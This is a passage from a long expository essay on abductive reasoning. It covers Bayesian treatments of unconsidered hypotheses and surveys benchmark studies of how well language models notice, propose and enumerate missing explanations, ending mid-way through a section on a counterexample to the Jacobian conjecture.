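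The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability, and many philosophers have concluded that standard Bayesianism must change to cope with new ideas. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson disagrees that it must change and treats a new idea as a finer division of existing possibilities. For example, someone holding a wrapped book may have considered only novels, poems and "something else." When they learn that short stories exist, they split "something else" into short stories and whatever remains. This describes well how a person takes in a new idea, but it doesn't give the inspector a probability for the catch-all.

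### Checking what a hypothesis predicts

The inspector doesn't need that number if she asks how well the listed hypotheses predicted the data. The statistician George Box recommended such checks in 1980, and Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended them in 2013 as an essential part of Bayesian practice. In their version, the statistician fits the model, draws parameter values from the posterior, and uses them to simulate many datasets. The statistician then compares some feature of the real data, such as the number of heads, with the same feature in the simulations. If the real value is far outside the simulated range, something is wrong with the model.

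For the coin, simple arithmetic can replace the simulation. If it lands heads 240 times in 400 flips, the odds in favour of the 50% hypothesis over the 80% hypothesis are about 480 trillion to 1. But under the 50% hypothesis, the expected number of heads is 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 10, so the result is four standard deviations away. A fair coin would land that far from 200 less than once in 10,000 tries. The reasoner therefore has reason to doubt the 50% hypothesis even if it hasn't thought of 60%.

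The check needs a fair amount of data. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the odds already favor the better hypothesis by 4,700 to 1, but the result is only two standard deviations from that hypothesis's prediction. A gap at least that large occurs by chance about one time in twenty.

Improbable evidence is not enough to suggest that every listed hypothesis is false, since even a fair coin gives each exact sequence of 400 flips a probability of one in 2⁴⁰⁰. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that people typically look for a new hypothesis when the evidence was very improbable under every listed hypothesis and more probable evidence was possible. The inspector's five positives meet both conditions. They were very improbable under every listed hypothesis, and even a careless kitchen had a 33% chance of producing no positives.

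The result also depends on which feature the statistician checks. A coin that alternates between heads and tails produces exactly 200 heads in 400 flips, so it passes a check on the number of heads. It fails a check on the number of changes between consecutive flips, which is 399 instead of about 200. Checking many features helps, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm.

Some Bayesians object to these checks because they name no alternative hypothesis. On their view, data can count against a hypothesis only if some alternative makes the data more probable. Gelman and Shalizi can answer that a failed check is a reason to look for a better model, even if it assigns that model no probability. The size and direction of the failure may also suggest where to look. Forty extra heads suggest a coin biased towards heads, although five positive tests point less clearly to the testing strips.

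### A robot that doubts its own goals

Andreea Bobu and colleagues built a version of this check into a robot arm in 2020. The robot learned what a person wanted from physical corrections, in which the person pushed the arm onto a different path. It represented each possible goal as a set of weights on features, such as the arm's height above the table. A common assumption in such systems is that people choose their corrections with probability

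P(correction | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the correction under that goal),

where β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the goal. If the designer fixes β at a high value, the robot attributes every push to one of the goals it can represent. Suppose a person pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop, and the push also raises the arm a little. A robot that represents height but not distance from the laptop will conclude that the person wants the arm higher.

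Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β as well, by comparing the effort of the actual push with the smallest effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If a person pushes hard sideways when a slight lift would have changed those features equally, the estimate of β falls and the robot adjusts its goal much less. A low estimate of β has a similar effect to a low learning rate η, but it reduces the weight of a correction only when that correction fits badly.

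The robot can't tell from a low β that the laptop matters. A clumsy person can also produce a low β, even when the robot is exactly right about what they want. In the group's later work, the robot could detect that a feature was missing, but a person had to teach it the feature by guiding the arm by hand.

### Making room for a new hypothesis

Suppose it now occurs to the inspector that her testing strips may be contaminated, so that every dish tests positive. Under standard Bayesianism, this hypothesis has a probability of zero and keeps it whatever the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism adds a rule for such moments. As long as the list stays the same, the reasoner uses Bayes' rule as usual and treats each probability as conditional on the truth being on the list. When a new hypothesis comes up, the reasoner takes it out of the catch-all and gives it a share *p* of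 the enlarged list. Each old hypothesis Hᵢ then shrinks in proportion:

new P(Hᵢ) = (1 − *p*) × old P(Hᵢ).

The reasoner applies this to the priors, as if it had thought of the new hypothesis at the start, and then uses Bayes' rule on the evidence again. It doesn't need to specify the catch-all's probability or likelihood, because they cancel when it compares two explicit hypotheses.

If the inspector gives each of her three hypotheses a prior of one third, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. In the coin example, if the reasoner thinks of the 60% hypothesis after 100 typical flips and gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the new one immediately has a probability of 88%. The reasoner doesn't need more flips to raise it from a low probability, because the first 100 already count as evidence.

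The answer depends heavily on a prior that the reasoner picks after seeing the data. If the inspector thinks that one in 100 batches of strips is contaminated, the odds of contamination over a careless kitchen fall from 3,125 to 1 to about 63 to 1. If she thinks it is one in 10,000, the careless kitchen is still more probable.

Counting old evidence causes another problem. After 400 flips of a coin, someone could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly those results and will behave like a fair coin from now on. This hypothesis fits the past perfectly, and the same person could propose an updated version after every flip. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method therefore loses a guarantee of standard Bayesianism, which is that a reasoner whose list includes the true hypothesis will eventually predict as well as if it had used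 that hypothesis alone. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. Under that rule, the inspector would have to test more dishes, preferably with fresh strips, before contamination could become the leading hypothesis.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø reached a similar rule from a theory of rational choice in 2013. They called it reverse Bayesianism. Bayes' rule rules out possibilities and keeps the proportions among those that remain, while their rule adds possibilities and keeps the proportions among the old ones. If P is the reasoner's probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

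P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) extended the rule to discoveries that also eliminate an old possibility. In its example, an injured athlete thinks a painkiller gives him a 50% chance of competing next month. He then learns that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it would rule out competing next month and might end his career. The probability that the drug gets him back in a month drops to zero, he adds a ruined career as a new possibility, and the rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities that remain.

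Chakravarty and Kelsey point out that reverse Bayesianism alone doesn't fully determine the new probabilities. In the coin example, it keeps the odds between the 50% and 80% hypotheses at 4,700 to 1, but it allows the new 60% hypothesis to have a probability of 1% or 88%.

Keeping the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses when adding a new one can also be a mistake. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who sees their partner, supposedly working late, enter their best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then somebody suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. The person now reasonably considers an affair less probable relative to friendship. A defender of keeping the old proportions could say that the person first adds the party to the list without changing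 them, then changes them in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial because the person learns nothing further that would explain the second step.

They accept that the rule may be defensible when the new hypothesis is incompatible with the old ones. The party hypothesis is compatible with the friendship hypothesis, because good friends are the people who would plan a party. An agent can therefore use the rule more safely when the faults on its list are mutually exclusive than when one may cause another.

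Neither rule tells the reasoner where to find a new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn explicitly leave the decision to introduce one outside their model.

### Do language models notice the gap?

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell that every listed answer is wrong. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and replaced the correct option with "None of the above". They left out questions where this change would make a wrong option defensible. For example, if "a fetus" is removed from the options, "an embryo" looks reasonable. As a control, they replaced a wrong option instead.

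Across 28 models, average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions and 67.4% when "None of the above" was a wrong option. When it was the right answer, accuracy fell to 35.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-V3 did best, falling from 90.8% to 65.7%, while Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80.2% to 20.6%. These models date from late 2023 to early 2025 and are far behind today's best. Such questions also lowered students' average scores, from 61.4% to 41.8%, in an earlier experiment that Tam and colleagues cite.

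The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects like business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem works out its own answer first and then looks for it among the options, whereas in business ethics it compares the options with one another. If so, a model can sometimes tell that the right answer is missing because it has already worked that answer out. But a model can also choose "None of the above" by rejecting the three wrong answers, without knowing the right one.

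Training can also make a model choose "None of the above" too readily. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on pairs of good and bad answers to such questions. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when another option was right. The average of the two still rose by about ten percentage points, so the model learned more than to pick "None of the above" more often.

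*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces Elenchos, a newer test in which models must also find the missing explanation. A model receives a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for defining and applying functions), and a second version whose rules may have changed. It must decide whether anything has changed and, if so, identify the altered rules. Frontier and mid-tier models often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to say how. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them. More reasoning brought only modest gains, though the researchers call that result preliminary.

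Any reasoner should find it easier to detect that a rule has changed than to identify the new rule. In the ordinary lambda calculus, applying a function means replacing every occurrence of its variable with the input. Suppose an altered version replaces only the first occurrence. Applying the function *x* + *x* to 3 then gives 3 + *x* instead of 3 + 3. This result proves that something has changed, but a rule that replaced every occurrence except the last would give the same result. To distinguish the two rules, a model has to think of both and then choose a test on which they differ, such as a function in which the variable occurs only once.

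Elenchos also makes noticing easier than it usually is. The model can compare the system with the original, and the question suggests that something may have changed, just as a "None of the above" option indicates that the right answer may be absent. An agent repairing a laptop usually has no original for comparison and no such hint.

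## Can language models propose the right explanation or only recognise it?

An agent that notices all its explanations are false still has to think of a better one. In most tests of abduction, the model only chooses from a list, so the results can't show whether it could do this. A few datasets also have a version in which the model writes the explanation itself, and models often score much lower on it. But part of that difference comes from how researchers mark the answers.

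### From short stories to rule bases

The modern tests began with ART, a dataset of 20,000 short everyday stories from *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), by Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues. Each story has a beginning and an end, and the explanation is whatever happened in between. In one story, the narrator's wife has a public holiday, and the couple then spend a relaxing evening on the couch. In one task, the model picks the more likely of two middles: they spent the day cycling at a lake, or they had no time to do anything. In the other, it is given only the beginning and end and writes the middle. The best models of 2019 chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people, and wrote a valid explanation 45% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

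Cycling fits the holiday story better, but someone who assumes that the narrator had to work that day could reasonably choose the other answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out in *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* (2023) that ART's answers came from many online workers, who may have relied on different unstated assumptions.

Later datasets used longer or stricter problems. True Detective consists of detective puzzles, each with a list of suspects. In one, a shop assistant last sees a customer alive at 10:36 and finds him stabbed to death in a fitting room at 11:10. The murderer is Justin Tanner, one of four suspects, who took a sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying it. According to the survey by Salimi and colleagues, people solve 47% of these puzzles on average, and the best solvers more than 80%.

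Other datasets, such as ProofWriter, give the model rules and facts, along with a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The model has to supply the missing fact. For example, if the rule is that cold people wear hats and the conclusion is that Anne wears a hat, the missing fact is "Anne is cold".

### Choosing and writing in AbductionBench

Moein Salimi, who led the survey, also led the largest comparison so far, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026). It tested eight language models on 27 existing datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and formal logic. The models ranged from GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash down to a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. None is among the strongest models of late 2026.

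In 21 of the datasets, the model has all the evidence from the start. In the other six, evidence arrives in turns or the model has to ask for it. The researchers took 50 problems from each of the 21 and ran every model six times on each problem, three times with an instruction to answer directly and three with an instruction to reason in writing first.

On ART, models scored 84.5% on average when they chose an explanation and 38.2% when they wrote one. On e-CARE, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, they averaged 82.8% when choosing and 47.5% when writing.

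### How much of the gap comes from missing hypotheses?

Correct guesses inflate the 46-point gap on ART, so it isn't the share of stories in which models failed to think of the right explanation. Both datasets offer two options, so blind guessing gives 50%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, a score of 84.5% means that it knew the answer 69% of the time and guessed correctly in half of the remaining cases. Correcting for guessing reduces the gap from 46 points to 31 on ART and from 35 to 18 on e-CARE.

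The guarantee that exactly one option is right also helps models. When Salimi and colleagues allowed them to select more than one, accuracy on the choosing tasks fell by 10.6 points on average. They also tested Jev, a commercial system that picks from a list and doesn't write text. It scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE, so a system can choose well on these short problems without being able to write an explanation. On True Detective, where the clues are spread over a long story, Jev scored only 36.0%, while the best language model scored 73.3%.

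The marking of written answers probably matters even more. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each answer with a single reference explanation. Its instructions were to accept different wording but give zero to any answer naming a different cause. If the reference for the holiday story is cycling at a lake, "we went hiking all day" should get zero, although it explains the relaxing evening just as well. The researchers checked samples of these marks by hand but didn't measure how often the marks were right.

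The e-CARE figures may not concern the same question. In the original dataset, the model picks a cause or an effect in the choosing task, while in the writing task it is given both and has to explain why one leads to the other. A model can correctly pick melting ice as the effect of salting a road without being able to explain why salt melts ice.

In their earlier survey, Salimi and colleagues marked written answers to both datasets more generously, accepting any valid explanation. Under this marking, GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, did better at writing explanations than at choosing them. They also used DDXPlus, a set of medical cases, and had the model either rank diseases from a list or name three without one.

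| Dataset and models | What counts as a correct written answer | Choosing | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, AbductionBench average | Same explanation as the reference | 84.5% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE, AbductionBench average | Same explanation as the reference | 82.8% | 47.5% |
| ART, GPT-5.4 in the survey | Any valid explanation | 87.2% | 94.0% |
| e-CARE, GPT-5.4 in the survey | Any valid explanation | 88.0% | 93.6% |
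| DDXPlus, GPT-5.4 in the survey | Right disease among the three named | 98.7% (in top three) | 63.0% |

The ART dataset can't show how often models miss the true explanation, because its stories are made up and there is no true account of what happened between the beginning and the end. Strict markers will reject good answers, but if markers are generous, the results only show that a model can write something plausible.

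DDXPlus is better evidence because each case has a correct diagnosis. With the list, GPT-5.4's first choice alone was right in 79.75% of cases, more often than the right disease appeared among its three unaided answers. So the list probably supplied diseases that the model would not have named. But it also ruled out every disease that wasn't on it, and the strict matching of disease names may have marked some correct unaided answers wrong. The 36-point difference is therefore an upper estimate of how often the right diagnosis was missing from the unaided answers.

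### Where reasoning in steps helps

A model might find more explanations if it reasons in writing before it answers. In AbductionBench, this helped most when the model could work towards the explanation from the given premises or findings. On NeuLR, a set of logic problems with a missing fact, the small model Gemma 4 E4B rose from 30.0% to 64.0%. On ProofWriter, the smaller E2B rose from 15.3% to 52.7%, but E4B fell from 39.3% to 17.3%.

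The small Qwen models made some of the largest gains. The version with four billion parameters, for example, rose from 13.3% to 68.0% on NeuLR. These gains are less reliable because the Qwen models often failed to follow the instructions for written reasoning, and the researchers scored only the runs that the models completed.

Written reasoning often lowered scores on tasks that required a more open-ended guess. On UNcommonsense, where models explain surprising outcomes, none of the eight models scored higher with written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna's score for proposing mechanisms in materials science fell from 76.7% to 64.7% with written reasoning. The largest drop was E4B's, from 40.0% to 2.7% on UniADILR, another logic dataset. A program marks UniADILR by exact match, so a correct idea in the wrong format gets zero, and this drop may be a poor measure of the model's ideas.

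Longer reasoning was also associated with lower accuracy. On short problems, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two reasoning steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. The extra steps may not have caused the errors, since models tend to write more about harder problems.

### Did the right explanation come up at all?

Salimi and colleagues also examined the reasoning that preceded wrong answers. They used a language model to divide the written reasoning of three of the larger models into steps and mark each step that mentioned the right explanation, whether to argue for it or against it. On average, the right explanation came up in 36% of the steps when the final answer was right and 16% when it was wrong.

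Much of this difference follows from how the researchers defined the measure. A model that reaches the right answer will nearly always mention it, while a model that reaches a wrong answer needn't mention the right one at all. In a three-step trace, a single mention gives 33%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure partly restates whether the answer was correct.

The average also does not distinguish missing hypotheses from dropped ones. The 16% could mean that models considered the right explanation in about one step in six of every unsuccessful trace, but it could equally mean that they considered it in a third of the steps in half of those traces and never in the other half. Many of the tasks also listed the right explanation among the options, so a model could discuss it without having come up with it.

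Measures that don't use the right answer differed less between successful and unsuccessful traces. Successful traces drew on 72% of the observations in the problem, and unsuccessful ones on 61%. Successful traces also compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly. But on the writing tasks, 70% of unsuccessful traces contained explanations that really differed from one another, compared with 59% of successful ones. This may be because models try more ideas when a problem is hard.

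GPT-5.6 Luna clearly dropped a hypothesis in its answer to the fitting-room murder. It deduced that Tanner had been in the fitting room at the right time and called him "a likely suspect". It then raised the possibility that he was a red herring, wrote that it needed to check the security footage, and named Ed Puckett as the killer, but Puckett had left the fitting room more than ten minutes before the assistant last saw the victim alive.

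### Finding the simplest explanation

Two other tests avoid the marking problem by giving each explanation a precise logical form that a program can check. They also supply every word and fact the answer requires, so a model can't fail for lack of background knowledge. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means neither test can show whether a model would think of a cause it hasn't been given, such as a wrong clock.

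*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) introduces InAbHyD, a set of reasoning problems. Occam's razor is the principle that simpler explanations are better, other things being equal. Each problem describes an invented hierarchy of categories but leaves out one or more statements, which the model has to infer from observations. In one problem, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy".

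The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy. A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. These three claims account for everything observed, but they don't predict whether gergits are rainy, and they make the resemblance between the three individuals a coincidence.

Sun and Saparov give an answer credit for weak accuracy if it explains all the observations, and for strong accuracy only if it matches the simplest explanation. They also calculate a quality score. If *n*(*h*) is the number of times that hypothesis *h* is needed to derive the observations, then

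quality = (average *n*(*h*) in the model's answer) / (average *n*(*h*) in the simplest answer).

An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero. In the example, "all dalpists are rainy" explains three observations, while each part of the clumsy answer explains only one, so the clumsy answer scores 1/3. When three people with scientific training picked the best of three answers to each of 100 problems, the highest-scoring answer matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for the shortest answer.

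With one missing statement and a single layer of categories, all the models had weak and strong accuracy above 80%. Problems with several missing statements were much harder. Adding one layer to the category tree lowered almost every model's accuracy from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of missing statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four layers, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but hardly ever in the simplest way. GPT-5.4 and o3, which had extra training in reasoning, did better than Llama 3 70B, but they too found a sufficient explanation much more often than the simplest one.

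Sun and Saparov read 200 of the answers and found four common errors:

- The model reverses a relation, as in "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals".
- It adds unnecessary hypotheses, for example that a subcategory is rainy when it has already said so of the whole category.
- It repeats an observation as its own explanation.
- It mentions a category or individual that isn't in the problem, usually one from the worked examples in the prompt.

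An answer can cover all the evidence and still include unnecessary hypotheses or repeated observations, so a check for sufficiency alone would miss them. Eight worked examples of similar difficulty improved the models' strong accuracy on the deeper trees, while eight easy ones made little difference.

### Explaining exceptions to a rule

The other test concerns rules that usually hold. In *ABD*, Batzoglou gave models a rule and several small groups of objects, and had them describe the objects that broke the rule. The problems use abstract letters, but an everyday version might use the rule that everyone who works with a nurse is supposed to be vaccinated. The model is told, for several small clinics, who is a nurse, who is vaccinated, who works with whom and who supervises whom. A few people break the rule, and the model has to write a single description of them that works for every clinic,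 such as "anyone who supervises somebody".

A program checks that everyone the description doesn't mark as an exception obeys the rule. A description that made everyone an exception would pass, so the program also counts the exceptions and compares them with the smallest number that would work. This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the program can choose the exceptions separately in each clinic, while a model must use one description for all of them. The program also tests the description on five new clinics.

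Batzoglou tested eleven models on 600 problems in early 2026. The results for four of them show the main pattern:

| Model | Works on the clinics shown | Exceptions above the minimum, per clinic | Length of description | Works on new clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 1.55 | 10.8 | 80.6% |
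| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 24.8% |

Length here is the number of logical symbols, so "anyone who supervises somebody" has a length of five.

A common error was excusing too many people. Even the models that nearly always found a working description included at least one unneeded exception per clinic, and typically about one more in each new clinic. When problems left some facts unknown and required the description to work however those facts turned out, more of the descriptions failed outright on new clinics. Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions worked on new clinics in 87% of the problems with complete facts, but in only 49% of the problems with unknown facts.

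GPT-5.4 made the opposite error. It came closest to the minimum number of exceptions, but its descriptions were very long, and only a quarter of them worked on new clinics. A long enough description can pick out the particular people who broke the rule without identifying anything they have in common. Batzoglou also compared descriptions of different lengths for the same problems. Among descriptions that worked on the original clinics, 85% of those no longer than the rule used to build the problem also worked on new clinics, compared with 28% of the longer ones.

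## How many of the possible explanations do language models find?

A model can write an explanation that fits all the evidence and still miss the true one, because several explanations may fit equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. If five explanations fit and are equally likely, listing four of them instead of one raises the chance of including the true one from 20% to 80%.

### Several structures for the same results

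Suppose a company runs a database, a login service and a website, and an engineer wants to know which of them need which others to work. She stops the database, and the other two fail. If nothing depends on itself in a circle, five structures fit this result:

- The login service and the website both need the database, but not each other.
- Both need the database, and the website also needs the login service.
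- Both need the database, and the login service also needs the website.
- The login service needs the database, and the website needs only the login service.
- The website needs the database, and the login service needs only the website.

Researchers draw such structures as causal graphs, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The engineer now stops only the login service, and the website fails. So the website must depend on the login service, but it may or may not also depend directly on the database, which leaves two possible structures. Stopping the website can't show which is right, because nothing depends on the website in either one. She needs a different kind of experiment, such as stopping the database while a stand-in keeps answering the login requests.

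### Counting the explanations a model finds

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tests models on problems small enough for a program to list every valid explanation. One task uses causal graphs with four to six nodes. In another, the model is given the top view of a grid and proposes an arrangement of blocks, none of which may float. If three squares look filled and each can hold one to three blocks, 27 arrangements fit the view. In the third task, the model proposes a rule that uses "and", "or" and "not" to predict whether a child has a trait, given which parents have it.

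If the model makes N proposals and M explanations are valid, the three measures are:

- validity = valid proposals / N
- uniqueness = proposals that differ from all earlier ones / N
- recovery = different valid explanations found / M

For example, a model might make five proposals after the engineer's first experiment, giving one valid structure three times, another valid structure once, and one structure that doesn't fit. Its validity would be 4/5, its uniqueness 3/5 and its recovery 2/5.

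Chen and colleagues usually allowed a model as many proposals as there were valid explanations, so it could reach full recovery only if it made no mistakes and never repeated itself. The model could see its earlier proposals, which should have helped it avoid repeats. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, all well behind today's best. The table shows recovery at the easiest and hardest of the three original levels.

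| Model | Causal graphs | Blocks | Inheritance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 98.8% | 100% → 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 95.1% | 100% → 47.4% |
| Grok 4 | 100% → 99.8% | 100% → 99.8% | 89.3% → 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2% → 79.5% | 96.3% → 85.2% | 82.9% → 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 77.5% → 51.1% | 100% → 48.7% | 69.9% → 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% → 6.7% | 59.3% → 14.3% | 38.1% → 14.1% |
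| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.0% → 2.3% | 18.5% → 6.0% | 29.0% → 11.0% |

The top three models found nearly every valid explanation in the first two tasks, so Chen and colleagues gave them larger problems, with 160 valid graphs or 125 valid arrangements of blocks. Every proposal was still valid, but the models found only 58% to 72% of the graphs and 65% to 79% of the block arrangements. A program that picked valid explanations at random, with no memory of its earlier picks, would find about 63%, which is more than Grok 4 found on the graphs.

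This repetition is called mode collapse, a model's tendency to repeat a few likely outputs and leave out other valid ones. Mode collapse and invalid proposals both cause missing hypotheses. On the hardest inheritance problems, 65.1% of GPT-5's proposals were valid and its recovery was 48.0%. In a problem with 100 valid rules and 100 proposals, that would mean about 35 invalid proposals and 17 repeats. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 32 invalid proposals and 54 repeats. More variety would therefore help GPT-4o a great deal, but GPT-5 would gain more from making fewer errors.

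Models also stopped too early. In one problem with 40 valid rules, GPT-4o found nine and indicated that it had found them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at 23 and Grok 4 at 22, apparently because they treated that number as sufficient. Chen and colleagues inferred these reasons from keywords in the models' reasoning.

The inheritance scores probably understate the models' ability. On the hardest problems, no model found any of the valid rules with four or five logical operators. But the benchmark counts two rules as different unless a few simple rearrangements turn one into the other. For example, it counts "the mother has the trait" and "the mother has the trait, and the mother or the father has it" as two explanations, though they are true of exactly the same families. With two parents, only 16 rules make different predictions, and a single observed family eliminates half of them. The 40 valid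 rules in the problem above therefore make at most eight different sets of predictions, so a model that leaves out the longer versions may not have missed anything that matters.

Chen and colleagues also used real data on whether yeast cells survived when biologists removed one or two of six genes. GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every rule that fitted the results, while Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 found none. Each added experiment on a pair of genes reduced the number of rules that fitted, and the experiment on one pair, whose joint removal kills the cell, eliminated far more than the others. A well-chosen experiment can therefore be a good substitute for listing more explanations, provided the true one is still on the list afterwards.

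### Asking for complex explanations separately

Because the models tended to propose simple rules, Chen and colleagues asked for rules at one level of complexity at a time, a method they call complexity-stratified decoding. The model first gives rules with no operators, then rules with exactly one, and so on, avoiding repeats.

On the inheritance task, the method raised recovery for four of the seven models. GPT-4o rose from 5.1% to 14.1%, Claude Opus 4 from 17.9% to 25.6%, Grok 4 from 33.3% to 37.2% and Llama 3.3 from 1.3% to 5.1%. But GPT-5 fell from 38.5% to 30.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.2% to 28.2% and DeepSeek-R1 from 25.6% to 6.4%. The average across the seven fell slightly, and no model using the method matched GPT-5 without it.

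The method found some rules that the models had otherwise missed. Grok 4's recovery of complex rules rose from zero to 17.2%, and three other models reached 3.4%. However, the researchers divided the proposals among the levels according to how many valid rules each level contained. Someone diagnosing a real fault wouldn't know those numbers, so even these modest gains may be hard to reproduce.

### Why more attempts may find little

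The obvious remedy for a short list is to ask again. Chen and colleagues give a simple calculation of how much this can achieve if the model draws each explanation independently from the same distribution. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of explanation *i* on each draw, adding up the chances that each valid explanation appears at least once gives the average number found:

average number found = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ].

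Now suppose that K favourite explanations share a total probability of α. Each favourite adds at most 1 to the sum, so together they add at most K. Any other explanation adds at most N*p*ᵢ, because its chance of appearing at least once can't exceed its average number of appearances. The other explanations have a total probability of at most 1 − α, so together they add at most N(1 − α). Therefore

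average number found ≤ K + N(1 − α).

If a model's five most likely explanations have 98% of the probability, 100 samples will contain at most 5 + 100 × 0.02 = 7 different explanations on average, however many are valid.

Suppose that 20 other explanations share the remaining 2% equally, so each has a probability of 0.001 per draw. If one of them is true, a run of 100 draws has about a 10% chance of including it. Making 1,000 draws would raise that chance to 63%. Reducing the favourites' share from 98% to 80% would have the same effect with 100 draws, because each of the others would then have a probability of 0.01.

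Plain resampling therefore does little for a model that strongly favours certain explanations. Changing the probabilities, through training or prompts for variety, has more potential. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals for three models on the hardest inheritance problems, recovery changed by −1.4 points for GPT-4o, +1.8 for Claude Opus 4 and −9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra proposals can't remove an explanation that a run has already found, so Gemini's drop must reflect differences between runs, but there was no sign of a large gain. Raising the temperature, which increases the chance of unlikely words, didn't reliably help either.

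The benefit of resampling also depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) examined models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check. Increasing the number of responses per problem from eight to 64 produced almost no new solutions on one set of problems, but 0.4 to 1.0 new solutions per problem on another. The paper counted solutions rather than explanations of evidence, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

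Different models may share some blind spots, so using several of them may not fill all the gaps. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compared models' and people's responses to open-ended tasks, and found that each additional model contributed less than the one before. The models also fell furthest behind people on the more unusual responses.

### Hypotheses of no effect

Language models seem to rarely propose null hypotheses, which say that there is no effect, relation or difference. For example, if a laptop stops loading pages the day after an update, the null hypothesis is that the update had nothing to do with it.

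In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the background and central question of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked them for hypotheses. One question was why loans to groups, in which every member is liable if one defaults, have higher repayment rates than loans to individuals. The human hypothesis was that members watch and pressure one another. A null hypothesis might be that shared liability has no effect after accounting for who joins such groups.

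The researchers then sent each of the papers' authors five of the models' hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

According to the abstract, no model spontaneously proposed null hypotheses, but the detailed results show only that scientists seldom proposed them and every model did so even less often. Reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than the others, but they also rarely suggested that there was no effect. Agents that could search the web rarely did either.

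Bao and colleagues counted null hypotheses using a text classifier they had trained on examples written by a language model, not the scientists' ratings. Their prompt asked for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, which may have discouraged nulls, since journals are less likely to publish them. The study is good evidence that these models seldom volunteered null hypotheses under such instructions, but it doesn't show that they would fail to produce them if asked.

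Bao and colleagues blame the training text, because scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished. But in their analysis of 39 million papers in medicine and social science, about a quarter of the abstracts contained a null claim. The training text therefore includes plenty of null findings, although reporting a null finding differs from proposing a null hypothesis in advance.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

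Newer models refuted several long-standing conjectures in 2026, so they can find ideas that experts missed for decades. The best-known case is the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of *n* complex numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume around each point, and if the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible in a small region around every point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

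In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, the map is

F(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*).

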